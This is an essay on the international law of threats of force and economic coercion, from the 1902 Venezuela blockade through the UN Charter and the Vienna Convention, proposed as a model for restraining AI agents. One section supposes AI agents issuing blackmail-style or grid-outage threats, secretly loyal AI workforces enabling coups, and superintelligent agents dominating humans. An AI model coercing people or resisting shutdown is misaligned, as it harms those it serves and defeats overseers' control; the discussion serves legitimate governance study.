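# International law on threats of force and economic coercion, and its use as a model for restraining powerful AI agents

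## What counts as a threat between states, and why the question reaches AI agents

In international law, a threat of force is an explicit or implied message that a state will use armed force, usually unless another state gives in to a demand. The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, forbids members to make such threats. It has no matching rule against economic coercion, which means threatening or inflicting economic harm to make a state change a policy. Governments have argued for decades over whether another rule of international law prohibits it. AI agents are AI systems that take actions to pursue goals, for themselves or for a person, company or state. Both subjects are relevant to them because some may come to hold a kind of power that only states have held so far.

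Lawyers treat a demand backed by military force very differently from one backed by economic pressure, even when both could have the same effect. Suppose State A wants an island that State B owns, and A's government says it will invade unless B cedes it. Now suppose A says instead that it will stop buying B's oil. If oil pays for most of B's budget, the second message could frighten B's ministers as much as the first, and B might give up the island in either case.

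### The parts of a threat

Each message has a demand (cede the island) and a harm (invasion, or the loss of the oil trade). A links them by promising to do the harm if B refuses and to hold off if B agrees. The threat cannot work without the second promise, because B has no reason to cede the island if it expects an invasion whatever it does.

A rule against threats can target the harm, the demand, or the link between them. It can forbid certain harms, whatever the demand. It can protect certain choices from pressure. Or it can forbid linking an otherwise lawful act to a demand, as blackmail law does when it punishes someone for demanding money to keep quiet about a true secret. Article 2(4), the Charter's rule on threats, targets the harm, while the dispute over economic coercion is mostly about the demand and the link. Some coercion does not fit this scheme. The international lawyer Marko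 Milanovic distinguishes this "extortion model" from a "control model", in which one state deprives another of a choice and need not demand anything.

Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses a threat to make someone act, or undo something already under way. Both of A's messages are meant to compel, while B's likely answer, "land on the island and we will sink your ships", is meant to deter. A deterrent threat can stand for decades and succeeds if nothing happens. To compel B, A has to set some kind of deadline and B has to back down in public, which is one reason strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence. The line between them depends on what counts as the status quo. If A has claimed the island for a century, for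 example, its ministers will say they are only resisting B's occupation.

### Article 2(4), treaty and custom

Article 2(4) tells UN members not to engage in "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The rule prohibits threats as well as the use of force, so A breaks it by delivering the invasion message, even if it never sends a ship.

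Article 2(4) binds only UN members, which are all states. A company, a rebel group or a piece of software has no duty under it, though a state may be responsible for what it does through them. The Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence under Article 51, if an armed attack occurs, or with authorisation from the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security.

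It is not entirely clear what counts as "force". Erin Pobjie, in the Lieber Institute's *The Meaning of Prohibited "Use of Force" in Article 2(4)*, lists cyber operations, attempted assassinations abroad and the jamming of satellites as grey areas, and treats it as an open question whether force means only physical or armed force. The prevailing view is that it means armed force. Article 41 of the Charter gives this view some support by including the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force". The invasion message therefore falls under Article 2(4) on any reading, but the oil message does not on the usual one.

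The prohibition also exists outside the Charter, in customary international law. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, custom is unwritten and binds states generally, even those that had no part in making the rule. According to the Peace Palace Library, a customary rule requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found in 1986 that the ban on threatening or using force is part of customary law as well as treaty law. Nicaragua had sued the United States, and an American reservation prevented the judges from applying the Charter itself, so they had to determine what the law would be without it.

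The judges held that a custom can forbid something states keep doing, because practice need only be consistent in general, and breaches leave a rule intact as long as states treat them as breaches. If A invades and then pleads self-defence, its plea even confirms the rule, because A is conceding that invasion needs an excuse. This reasoning is a little convenient, since it counts even insincere excuses as support for the rule. But it does imply that the ban would be seriously damaged if A declared that strong states may take islands and other states agreed.

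### Who enforces the rule

If B complains to the Security Council, the Council can find that A's conduct threatens the peace, order economic measures under Article 41 and, if those look inadequate, authorise military action under Article 42. Each decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but the Charter doesn't require this for votes on sanctions or force, so if A is a permanent member, it can veto measures against itself.

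B could go to court instead, if A has accepted the court's jurisdiction. If B won and A ignored the judgment, B could take the matter to the Security Council under Article 94. The Council may act "if it deems necessary", but B would face the same veto there. The UN also has no army of its own. Under Article 43, members were supposed to sign agreements placing forces at the Council's disposal, but no member has ever concluded one. States therefore do most of the enforcement themselves.

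### Pressure without force

The oil message comes under a different rule, non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other has the right to decide freely. Lawyers call those matters the reserved domain. One example is whether a country has a king or a president, and the International Court of Justice also includes economic systems and foreign policy. The domain shrinks as a state makes promises. A government that has agreed by treaty to admit its neighbour's fishing boats, for instance, is no longer free to refuse them.

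The test also requires coercion. An ambassador who criticises B's new voting law on television is meddling in the everyday sense, but not coercing anyone. A government that arms B's rebels and offers to stop once B repeals the law is coercing B, and so breaks the rule.

B's decision to keep an island that plainly belongs to it is surely within its reserved domain, so A is targeting a protected choice in both messages. Opinion is divided on whether refusing to buy oil is coercion. In the Nicaragua case, the judges declined to treat American cuts in aid and sugar imports, and then a general trade embargo, as unlawful intervention. They added that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or some other specific duty requires it. This helps A's case considerably, but the United States had not asked for Nicaraguan territory, and the judges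 dealt with the intervention point in one sentence, so the scope of the ruling is debatable.

Two further terms, retorsion and countermeasure, describe what states may do to one another without the Council's permission. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies rules, distinguished them in its commentary on state responsibility. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty, such as cancelling a voluntary aid programme after a diplomatic insult. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a duty but that the law allows in response to another state's earlier breach. For example, if B shuts A's airlines out of its airports in violation of an aviation treaty, A may suspend the landing rights that the treaty gives B's airlines.

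Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate, target only B and not involve force, and they should be reversible as far as possible. A must end them once B has put things right. If it turns out that B broke no rule, A has itself broken the law by taking them.

If a treaty obliged A to buy B's oil, refusing to buy it would be a breach. A could not defend the refusal as a countermeasure, because B does nothing wrong by keeping its own island. Without a trade treaty, the refusal looks like retorsion, which covers only acts that break no duty. But states also have a duty not to intervene in each other's affairs, and if using the oil trade to extract an island counts as coercion, the boycott breaches that duty and is not retorsion. Its legality then depends on whether tying a lawful act to an improper demand makes the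 act unlawful. Domestic law treats blackmail this way, but international law has not settled the question.

Self-help also favours stronger states. The International Law Commission described countermeasures as a feature of a "decentralised system" and warned that inequality between states makes them easier to abuse. If B is small, it may be fully entitled to suspend A's landing rights, but doing so may have little effect on A.

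### State-like power

An AI agent would have state-like power if it could inflict grave harm, or withhold something others depend on, and no stronger authority could reliably prevent it. An agent able to black out a country's power grid could make a threat similar to A's threat to invade. If an agent ran the country's ports or cleared its payments, it could threaten to stop, which would be similar to A's threat over oil.

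The capacity for harm is the less speculative part. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run. As recently as April, the institute had reported that a model had got through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. However, the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and breaking into a simulated company does not show that the models could break into a power grid. The tests also don't show that the models meet the last part of the definition, since OpenAI can presumably still switch them off.

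The fullest account of the power to withhold is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Replacing those people with AI systems would remove that check, and Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if the systems were as efficient as the human brain. The main risk it describes is that a person or small group could command such a workforce, including one that is secretly loyal to them. State-like power might therefore belong to an AI agent or to the few people behind it, and the target of a threat might not be able to tell which.

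Most agents today have no such power, because somebody can stop them. If a company's scheduling agent threatens to leak an executive's emails, the company can shut it down and a court can punish anyone who set it up to make the threat. Blackmail law is the better model for such cases. The comparison with states applies when those remedies fail, for instance when copies of an agent run in several countries that will not cooperate, or when a government relies on an agent so heavily that switching it off would hurt more than giving in.

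Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become subjects of law in practice, and also to use, write and enforce it. This assumes that a legal order can reach them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers the case where none can, and concludes that without a third party to enforce the rules, humans and AI are "in a world of statelessness". States have always dealt with one another under roughly those conditions. Their law on threats is the obvious place to look for rules that do not assume a reliable higher authority, and there are eighty years of evidence about which rules states kept.

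The same paper describes a scenario that counts against a flat ban on economic threats. An AI is far too strong for humans to punish, and they protect themselves by threatening to produce only what they need to live on, which would leave little worth taking. This is the same kind of threat as the oil message, but the weaker side is making it. A flat ban would take away the only threat that side can realistically make.

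A more basic worry is that rules between states may work only among rough equals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI and humans to two countries with nuclear weapons, each aware that the other can destroy it. Both have reason to bargain, but that reason disappears if one finds a nearly certain way to destroy the other. The paper notes that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker group. It concludes that people should either not build superintelligent agents or make them safe by design first. Plenty of tiny states survive among much stronger ones, but a strong state that swallows a small one has other strong states to worry about, and a single dominant agent might not.

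Article 2(4) does not bind AI agents, so it can serve here only as a model. One agent might say "give me the servers or I black out the city", and another "give me the servers or I stop working for you". The question is which of the distinctions states have drawn between such messages could help restrain an agent with power comparable to a state's.

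## From gunboat debt collection to the UN Charter, 1902 to 1949

In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy sent warships to blockade Venezuela. Its president, Cipriano Castro, had refused to pay the country's foreign debts or to compensate Europeans for losses in its recent civil wars. Britain and Germany delivered ultimatums on 7 December and started the blockade two days later. Castro had expected the United States to intervene under the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, but President Theodore Roosevelt did not mind Europeans collecting debts as long as they took no land. In February 1903 Castro pledged 30% of the customs revenue of two major ports to pay the claims, and the fleets left. A year later the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague ruled that the three blockading states should be paid from that money before creditor states that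 had not sent ships.

The law of the time gave Castro little legal basis for complaint. According to Sturchler's *The Threat of Force in International Law*, nineteenth-century states could go to war for any reason, and the threats that led up to a war were as lawful as the war itself. In peacetime, a threat of force counted as intervention and was lawful only as a proportionate response to an earlier injury, but a government could escape this limit by declaring war. In 1890, a proposal by Argentina and Brazil to condemn conquest and treat land cessions made under threat of war as void won wide approval at an inter-American conference. Sturchler considers this the first international attempt to regulate military threats, though the proposal never became binding.

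### The Drago doctrine and the Porter Convention

During the blockade, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, sent Washington a note arguing that public debt could not justify a European power's armed intervention in an American state or occupation of its territory. Drago accepted that states must pay what they owe. But he argued that lenders know no court can seize a government's property, and they set their interest rates accordingly. Since the interest already compensated them for that risk, they could not also call on a navy to collect the debt.

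Roosevelt drew a different lesson. In 1904 he announced that the United States might itself intervene in Latin American countries guilty of "chronic wrongdoing", partly so that European creditors would have no excuse to. The following year American officials took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses and used part of the revenue to pay the country's foreign creditors.

A weaker form of Drago's idea became treaty law in 1907. At the second Hague Peace Conference, the American delegate Horace Porter proposed what became the Porter Convention, in which states agreed not to use armed force to recover contract debts that another government owed to their nationals. The promise lapsed if the debtor state refused or ignored an offer of arbitration, prevented the arbitration from starting, or failed to comply with the award. Drago, who represented Argentina at the conference, disliked this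 exception because it seemed to legitimize force when those conditions were met, and Argentina signed only with reservations.

The convention restricted only the use of force to collect contract debts. A creditor state could still use force over a border dispute or an insult. It could arguably also use force over war damage, which made up much of the European case against Castro, because compensation for a looted warehouse is not a contract debt. The text does not mention threats either. A creditor could offer arbitration with a fleet offshore, and the debtor would know that the convention allowed the creditor to use force if the offer was refused.

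### War without the name

Article 11 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the 1919 treaty that set up the UN's predecessor, made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League". The League's Council could therefore discuss a threat and try to calm the dispute, but making a threat did not in itself break any rule. The Covenant also allowed some wars. Article 12 required members to submit a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and then wait three months after the outcome before resorting to war. A government could therefore threaten to fight once the three months were up.

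Another problem was force that states did not call war. In August 1923 gunmen murdered an Italian general who was surveying the border between Greece and Albania. Benito Mussolini demanded 50 million lire from Greece, then bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu, insisting that this was not an act of war. Greece paid and Italy withdrew. The League asked a committee of jurists whether coercive measures short of war were compatible with the Covenant, and they answered that it depended on the case.

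In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and agreed to settle disputes only by peaceful means. The pact has no clause on threats, though one could argue that using threats of force to extract concessions is not a peaceful means. It also kept the word "war", which Sturchler identifies as the main defect of the law between 1919 and 1945, because a government could avoid the ban by not calling its military action a war. Japan, a party to the pact, occupied Manchuria from 1931 without declaring war.

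The American states took another approach in the Montevideo Convention of 1933. In Article 11 they promised not to recognise territory or "special advantages" that a state had obtained by force. They defined force to include "threatening diplomatic representations" and "any other effective coercive measure", as well as the use of arms. If State A frightens State B into ceding its island, the other parties must go on treating the island as B's, which reduces what A gains from the threat. A may still gain enough if it mainly wants the land and cares little about the title. Japan held on to Manchuria although the United States had announced in 1932 that it would not recognise the conquest. The definition also mattered later, because it shows that diplomats of the 1930s could use the word "force" for pressure without weapons.

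### Berlin, March 1939

Emil Hácha, the elderly president of Czechoslovakia, travelled to Berlin on 14 March 1939 to save what he could of a country that had already lost its borderlands to Germany. Adolf Hitler met him after one in the morning and said that German troops would march in at six. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, threatened to bomb Prague if the Czechs resisted. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. At around four o'clock Hácha signed a declaration that placed the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands, and German troops occupied the country that day against almost no resistance.

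The law at the time did not clearly settle whether the signature was valid. Lawyers regarded a treaty as void if someone had coerced the person who signed it, for example by holding a pistol to an envoy's head, but as valid if someone had coerced the state. Otherwise, a defeated country could have repudiated almost any peace treaty. Göring was bullying an exhausted man in person, which suggests that the declaration was void, but he did it by threatening a city, which resembles coercion of the state. States first wrote a general rule voiding treaties obtained by an unlawful threat of force in 1969.

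The 1928 pact against war did not fit the case either. Germany had renounced war, but it could claim that it had not fought one, because a threat had ended Czechoslovakia's independence almost without a shot. The main treaties of the time were written about fighting. After the war, the Nuremberg prosecutors charged the seizure of Czechoslovakia as an act of aggression, but the first *war* of aggression in their indictment was the attack on Poland.

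### San Francisco, 1945

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers both problems, since it replaces "war" with "the threat or use of force". Sturchler traces the phrase to the US State Department, which drafted it before the major Allies met at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 to work out their proposals for the UN. It was meant to stop governments from evading the rule by calling their military operations something other than war. He thinks the drafters meant threat and force to describe a single wrong, though lawyers then debated force at length and wrote hardly anything about threats for sixty years.

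The other states gave their views at the San Francisco conference, which opened in April 1945. The index to the conference's records (United Nations, 1955) lists comments or amendments on this paragraph from seventeen governments, most of them small or middling powers. Some, notably Australia, wanted an explicit reference to territorial integrity and political independence, and the final text included one.

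Brazil proposed to extend the ban on force to "the threat or use of economic measures", which would have covered oil boycotts as well as invasions. A committee took up the paragraph on 4 June, heard from delegates of Belgium, Brazil, France, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and voted down Brazil's proposal at the same meeting. The next day it rejected amendments from New Zealand and Panama. The full conference approved the Charter on 25 June.

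The printed record of the discussion on 4 June fills only parts of two pages, though lawyers have since based many arguments on the vote.

Norway also proposed an amendment to the paragraph at the conference, and the committee's rapporteur reported that the existing text already covered what Norway wanted. In a passage that Pobjie's *Prohibited Force* reproduces in a footnote, the rapporteur explained that the Charter does not authorise "the unilateral use of force or similar coercive measures". The phrase "similar coercive measures" gives some support to reading Article 2(4) as covering economic pressure, but it is too vague to be strong evidence. The next sentence of the report is about the use of *arms* in self-defence, and in 1945 the obvious measures similar to force were naval blockades and armed reprisals, which states had been using while denying that they were at war.

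### Does "force" mean armed force?

States argued over the meaning of "force" in the 1960s, in the UN committee that drafted the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. Newly independent and developing countries mostly wanted it to include economic and political pressure, while the United States, Britain and a number of others insisted that it meant only armed force. Pobjie (2024) sets out each side's arguments in *Elements of 'Use of Force'*.

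The best textual argument for the broad reading is that the word in Article 2(4) is "force", whereas "armed force" appears elsewhere in the Charter, which suggests that the drafters left the adjective out for a reason. But Article 44 also has "force" without the adjective, and nobody doubts that it means armed force there, because the article begins with the Security Council having "decided to use force" and then turns to how members will supply the troops. The drafters were evidently not careful about the adjective. This removes most of the argument's strength, although it doesn't prove that they meant the same thing in both articles.

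Supporters of the broad reading also relied on the end of Article 2(4), which forbids force "in any other manner inconsistent with" the UN's purposes. This clause seems to me the wrong basis for that reading.

Those words widen the list of things a state may not use force against, but they do not change what force means, so they apply to a boycott only if it counts as force.

Defenders of the narrow reading pointed to the preamble of the UN Charter (United Nations, 1945), which states the aim of ensuring "that armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest". If Article 2(4) carries out this aim, "force" in that article naturally means armed force. The preamble is decent evidence of what the founders had in mind, but Article 2(4) could still prohibit more than the preamble mentions.

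Article 41's wording on economic sanctions supports the narrow reading less than it first appears to. It shows that an embargo is not *armed* force, which both sides accept. They disagree about whether there is any other kind of force.

The argument from Article 51 is that if a boycott counted as force, its victim would claim a right to shoot back in self-defence. Opponents of the broad reading feared this, as did some of its supporters. That right would not follow in law, because Article 51 requires an armed attack, so a state could be the victim of unlawful economic force and still have no right to fire. The argument is more convincing as a prediction of what governments would claim. Japan's wartime leaders defended their attacks of 1941 partly as a response to Western economic pressure, including the American oil embargo, and the judges at the Tokyo trial had to reject that defence.

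Both sides cited the vote on Brazil's amendment in their favor. Those who read "force" narrowly argued that Brazil would not have proposed the amendment if "force" already covered economic measures, and that the committee would not have rejected it if members had wanted such measures covered. Those who read "force" broadly replied that the committee rejected the wording because it was unnecessary. According to United Nations minutes from 1964, one delegate also replied that Brazil's actual aim was to link the question of intervention to the question of force, so the amendment's defeat could support quite different conclusions.

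The claim that the words were unnecessary is hard to believe, since Brazil at least must have thought they added something. The delegate's point is more convincing, because Brazil's wording covered every "economic measure", which on its face includes an ordinary tariff. A government could vote against wording that broad and still believe that starving a neighbour into submission was unlawful. So although the vote is good evidence that Article 2(4) does not cover economic coercion, it is poor evidence that the delegates thought such coercion was lawful.

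Pobjie supports the prevailing, narrow reading. She argues that the word "force" is ambiguous and that states never reached a later agreement on what it means, so the rules of treaty interpretation allow a reader to turn to the drafting history. There, she finds that the rejection of Brazil's proposal settles the question. Her reading depends on physical effect, so an act without any conventional weapon, such as diverting a river across a border, might qualify as force.

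The newly independent states objected that they had not taken part in drafting the Charter in 1945, and no reading of the records from that year could answer this objection. They also argued that economic pressure could be more dangerous than armed force to a developing country. Both points may well be true, but they are reasons to change the rule or add a new one, and the states' opponents told them to use the Charter's amendment procedure. The opponents also complained that nobody had produced a legally satisfactory definition of economic pressure.

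### Bogotá, 1948

In April 1948, at Bogotá, the American states signed the Charter of the Organization of American States. Article 16, now Article 20, forbids a state to use or encourage "coercive measures of an economic or political character" to force another state's sovereign will and obtain advantages from it.

The clause is worded much more tightly than Brazil's 1945 text. A tariff that state A imposes to protect its farmers falls outside it, because A is not using the tariff to force state B to do something. A's threat to stop buying B's oil unless B hands over an island fits the clause almost word for word. The charter gives little help with the difficult cases between these two, because it doesn't define "coercive" and "advantages of any kind" could include a reasonable trade concession. It also set up no court with automatic power to decide whether a state had broken the clause.

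Both the United States and Brazil signed. Three years after San Francisco, governments that wanted to prohibit economic coercion were able to draft an explicit ban, and they put it in a different article from the one on the use of force. This supports the narrow reading of Article 2(4), at least slightly. The United States, the strongest economic power of the period, also accepted a treaty rule against economic coercion, though one that applied only among American states.

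### The Corfu Channel case

The first contested case before the International Court of Justice involved a show of force in the strait between Corfu and Albania. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired towards two British cruisers passing through the strait. Albania then insisted that foreign ships ask permission before passing. Britain answered that its ships had a right to pass and would fire back if fired on. On 22 October it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through with crews at action stations. Both destroyers struck mines, and more than forty sailors died.

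Albania argued that the voyage was a political demonstration and had violated its sovereignty. In April 1949 the judges accepted that Britain had meant to test Albania's attitude and "to demonstrate such force" that Albania would not fire again. They still found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage was lawful. The ships had a right to use the strait, Albania had wrongly denied that right, and the guns were in their normal peacetime position, pointing along the ships and not at the shore. The judges did not think it unreasonable to have the crews ready after Albania's shots in May.

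So a state's warships may sail past another state's coast visibly ready to fight, at least where they have a right to sail there and are prepared only to answer an attack. Britain meant to deter, and it threatened only to defend itself. The judges decided the point on Albania's sovereignty and the right of passage, and gave no general test for when a display of force becomes a threat under Article 2(4). They might well have decided differently if the guns had been aimed at the shore, or if Britain had wanted a port.

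Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy returned and swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, with a large covering force nearby. Britain said that it needed the mines as evidence and that the operation threatened neither Albania's territorial integrity nor its political independence. The judges unanimously rejected this defence. They called the right of intervention Britain claimed "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said that in practice only the most powerful states could use it. The court imposed no penalty beyond declaring that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

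Albania received the harsher judgment. The judges found that it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, and they ordered it to pay Britain £843,947. Albania refused, and the two governments did not settle the debt until 1992.

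## The campaign to outlaw economic coercion, 1960 to 1974

Seventeen countries joined the United Nations in 1960, sixteen of them African. Together with the Asian and Latin American members, they could soon win almost any vote in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. Many of these countries spent the next fifteen years trying to write a ban on economic coercion into international law. The San Francisco conference had rejected Brazil's amendment to add such a ban in 1945.

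### What each side feared

Most of the new states depended on one or two exports, and often on aid from the country that had ruled them. Some had already seen how quickly trade and aid could stop. When Guinea voted in 1958 against joining the community that Charles de Gaulle had designed for France's colonies, France ended its aid and pulled out its officials. In July 1960 the United States cancelled most of the rest of Cuba's sugar quota for the year, after Cuba seized the refineries of American and British oil companies. The Hickenlooper Amendment, which Congress passed in 1962, required the president to suspend aid to countries that took American property without moving to pay for it, and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) lost aid under it the next year. The Soviet bloc used economic pressure too, cutting off trade with Yugoslavia after Stalin broke with Tito in 1948, and Yugoslavia became a persistent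 supporter of a ban on such pressure.

Under the law of the time, most of these measures were retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, because no state has a general duty to give aid or buy sugar. A rule that protected Ceylon would have had to forbid using a lawful act (ending aid) to press a demand (that Ceylon pay the oil companies).

Western governments controlled most of the aid and the largest markets, so a ban on economic coercion would have restricted them more than anyone else. Their lawyers objected mainly that nobody could say what it would cover. In 1964 Britain told the UN committee working on the subject that states in an interdependent world will inevitably try to influence one another's policies, and that this is desirable. A rule that did not separate influence from coercion would cover almost every trade negotiation. Western governments also regarded embargoes as a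 substitute for war, and a government forbidden to use either has little left except protest.

The campaign's supporters accepted economic pressure in some cases. In November 1962 the General Assembly voted by 67 to 16, with 23 abstentions, to ask members to boycott South African goods and close their ports to South African ships because of apartheid. The usual defence was that apartheid breached South Africa's obligations under the UN Charter, so South Africa was not free to decide the matter. This is coherent, but it makes the legality of an embargo depend on the demand behind it, so states have to agree on which demands are proper.

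### Resolution 2131

In April 1965 American marines landed in the Dominican Republic during a civil war. Later that year the Soviet Union proposed that the UN General Assembly condemn intervention, as a delegate recalled at the United Nations' *72nd meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968). The proposal led to the Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (1965), or Resolution 2131. Its second paragraph forbids a state to use "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" in order to make that state subordinate its sovereign rights or to secure advantages of any kind from it.

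The wording is close to the clause the American states had signed at Bogotá in 1948, but it covers every state. A later paragraph extends it to groups of states. Another preserves the Security Council's powers, so the Council can still order an embargo.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 109 votes to none, with only Britain abstaining. The United States voted in favour but described the text as a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law. This description had a legal basis, since Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. They can still be evidence of customary law if governments vote for them believing that they state existing law, but the United States, the world's largest economy, had said that it did not believe this.

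### The Friendly Relations Declaration

A slower project was meant to produce something closer to law. In December 1962 the Assembly had listed several principles of the Charter for study. A United Nations working paper shows the ban on threats and force first on the list, which also included non-intervention. The drafting committee, which first met in Mexico City in 1964, could put economic pressure under either principle. A boycott could breach Article 2(4) itself if it fell under the ban on force, but under non-intervention it would be a separate wrong, with no suggestion that the victim could respond as it would to an attack. The committee's first report to the United Nations discussed economic pressure as part of the definition of force.

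In 1966, a majority of the committee voted to abide by Resolution 2131 on non-intervention. Western members objected because they had accepted the resolution as a political statement and now wanted to negotiate the wording of a legal rule.

The committee never agreed on the meaning of force, and the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) leaves the word undefined. The declaration addresses economic coercion twice, first in the preamble, which recalls a duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against a state's political independence or territorial integrity. Resolution 2131 (1965) had prohibited economic coercion intended to subordinate another state's sovereign rights *or* to secure advantages from it. The declaration's section on non-intervention repeats that clause but replaces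 "or" with "and".

On a strict reading, this change narrows the clause. Suppose State A stops buying State B's oil to make B release a newspaper editor from prison. A is interfering with B's courts but gains no obvious advantage, so it might break the 1965 clause but not the 1970 one. A single conjunction is weak support for that distinction, and a bigger problem is that neither text defines "coerce". It could mean pressure that leaves B no real choice, or any pressure that B would rather avoid. "Sovereign rights" is also undefined, so it is unclear how far a state may go in pressing another to change its tariffs, its alliances or its treatment of foreign companies.

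The Declaration is much clearer about armed threats than about economic ones. It forbids states to recognise as legal any territory that another state has acquired by the threat or use of force, which extends to the whole world a promise the American states made at Montevideo in 1933. It does not forbid them to recognise territory acquired through economic threats, such as the threat of an oil boycott.

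The Assembly adopted the Declaration without a vote on 24 October 1970. Pobjie reports that seventy-nine delegations made statements about the text around that time. Britain's delegate insisted that the Declaration had to be read together with the positions delegations had put on record. Nigeria's delegate, speaking for the African group, regretted that the committee had not accepted that force includes economic and political pressure. Some delegations argued that the preamble gave force this meaning anyway, since it listed examples of unlawful force, while others complained that a line in the preamble was not enough. The consensus therefore covered the wording, but it is weak evidence that governments had accepted any particular limit on their own trade policies.

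### The bargain at Vienna

While that committee was still working, delegates from 110 countries met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to write a treaty on the law of treaties. One draft article made a treaty void if a state had obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles. Nineteen states, among them India, Ghana, Yugoslavia, Algeria and Kuwait, proposed adding the words "including economic or political pressure". The idea had wide support in Asia and Africa. Most members of a sub-committee of AALCO, a body where Asian and African governments consult on legal questions, favoured a similar addition, although the Japanese member preferred the draft as it stood.

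Western delegations thought the amendment would leave many treaties open to challenge. A government that had leased out a naval base because it needed the money could later argue that its need had been a form of pressure. According to the Secretary of State's report in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), the American delegation mainly wanted precise grounds of invalidity and a procedure to guard against spurious claims. Richard Kearney and Robert Dalton, both members of that delegation, later wrote that the amendment would have passed by a substantial majority. But its sponsors had heard in private that passing it could wreck the conference.

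The delegates accepted a Dutch proposal to postpone the vote and allow informal talks. On 7 May 1968 the Netherlands introduced a separate declaration condemning military, political or economic pressure in the making of treaties. The committee adopted the declaration without a formal vote, and the nineteen states did not press their amendment (United Nations, 1971).

Two other votes that day affected the rule on force. The committee voted 49 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to replace the reference to the Charter's principles with "the principles of international law embodied in the Charter", which ties the rule to general law as well as to the obligations of UN members. It also rejected, by 55 to 2, a proposal from Japan and South Vietnam that would have voided a treaty only if someone had reported the threat to a UN body and that body had failed to act. President Hácha could hardly have met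 that condition in the few hours he had in Berlin before German troops marched.

In its final form, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* from the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties "solemnly condemns" all such pressure and deplores its use in the past. The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, the formal record of the meeting, rather than the treaty. Joining the treaty therefore does not bind a state to the declaration, and nothing in the declaration makes a treaty void.

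The Vienna Convention has two articles on coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it through "acts or threats directed against" the state's representative. The United States, Australia and France had each proposed to let the victim state decide whether to invoke the coercion, and the French version lost by 42 votes to 33. Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself, and makes a treaty void if one party procured it by an unlawful threat or use of force. The declaration that Hácha signed in Berlin would probably be void under both articles. A state that signs under such a threat can still contest the treaty after staying quiet about it, although it may lose a claim of fraud or bribery that way.

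Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in which state B gives up an island is void if state A obtained it by threatening invasion, but valid if A threatened only to stop buying B's oil, at least on the usual view of what force means. The bargain struck at the conference did not fully settle what counts as force, because Article 52 takes its meaning of the word from the UN Charter. When Syria joined the convention in 1970, it declared that Article 52 also covers economic, political and psychological coercion. Britain replied that the conference had dealt with that subject in its declaration. The convention came into force in 1980, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* page now lists 118 parties. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

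### Iceland and the Royal Navy

The International Court of Justice relied on Article 52 seven years before the convention came into force. In 1958 Iceland had extended its exclusive fishing zone to 12 miles, and Britain had sent warships to protect trawlers that kept fishing there. The two governments settled in 1961 through an exchange of notes, in which Britain accepted the 12-mile zone and Iceland agreed that either side could take a dispute over any further extension to the court. When Iceland announced a 50-mile zone in 1972, Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear, but its foreign minister wrote to the court that the 1961 notes had been exchanged while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose the 12-mile limit.

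The judges treated this letter as a veiled claim of duress. In their ruling on jurisdiction in the Fisheries Jurisdiction case, adopted by fourteen votes to one on 2 February 1973, they held that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void under contemporary law, citing both the Charter and Article 52. But they said they could not consider so serious an accusation on the basis of "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence". They concluded from the negotiating history that the two governments had bargained freely and as equals.

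Luis Padilla Nervo, a former foreign minister of Mexico, dissented. He argued that a great power can put pressure on a small nation in many ways, even by insisting diplomatically that it accept the great power's view. The navy's presence inside the fishing limits could be enough pressure, even if it never fired. He added that some of the pressures that produce supposedly free treaties are real even though they leave no documents behind.

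This is hard to dispute as a description of diplomacy, but it is less useful as a legal test, because a small state could use it to escape almost any agreement with a large one. Large states would then have little reason to make agreements with small ones. The majority's approach also has weaknesses. The majority heard from only one party, and a court that demands documentary proof will tend to miss the threats that work best, since a government that can convey a threat by stationing a frigate offshore does not need to write anything down.

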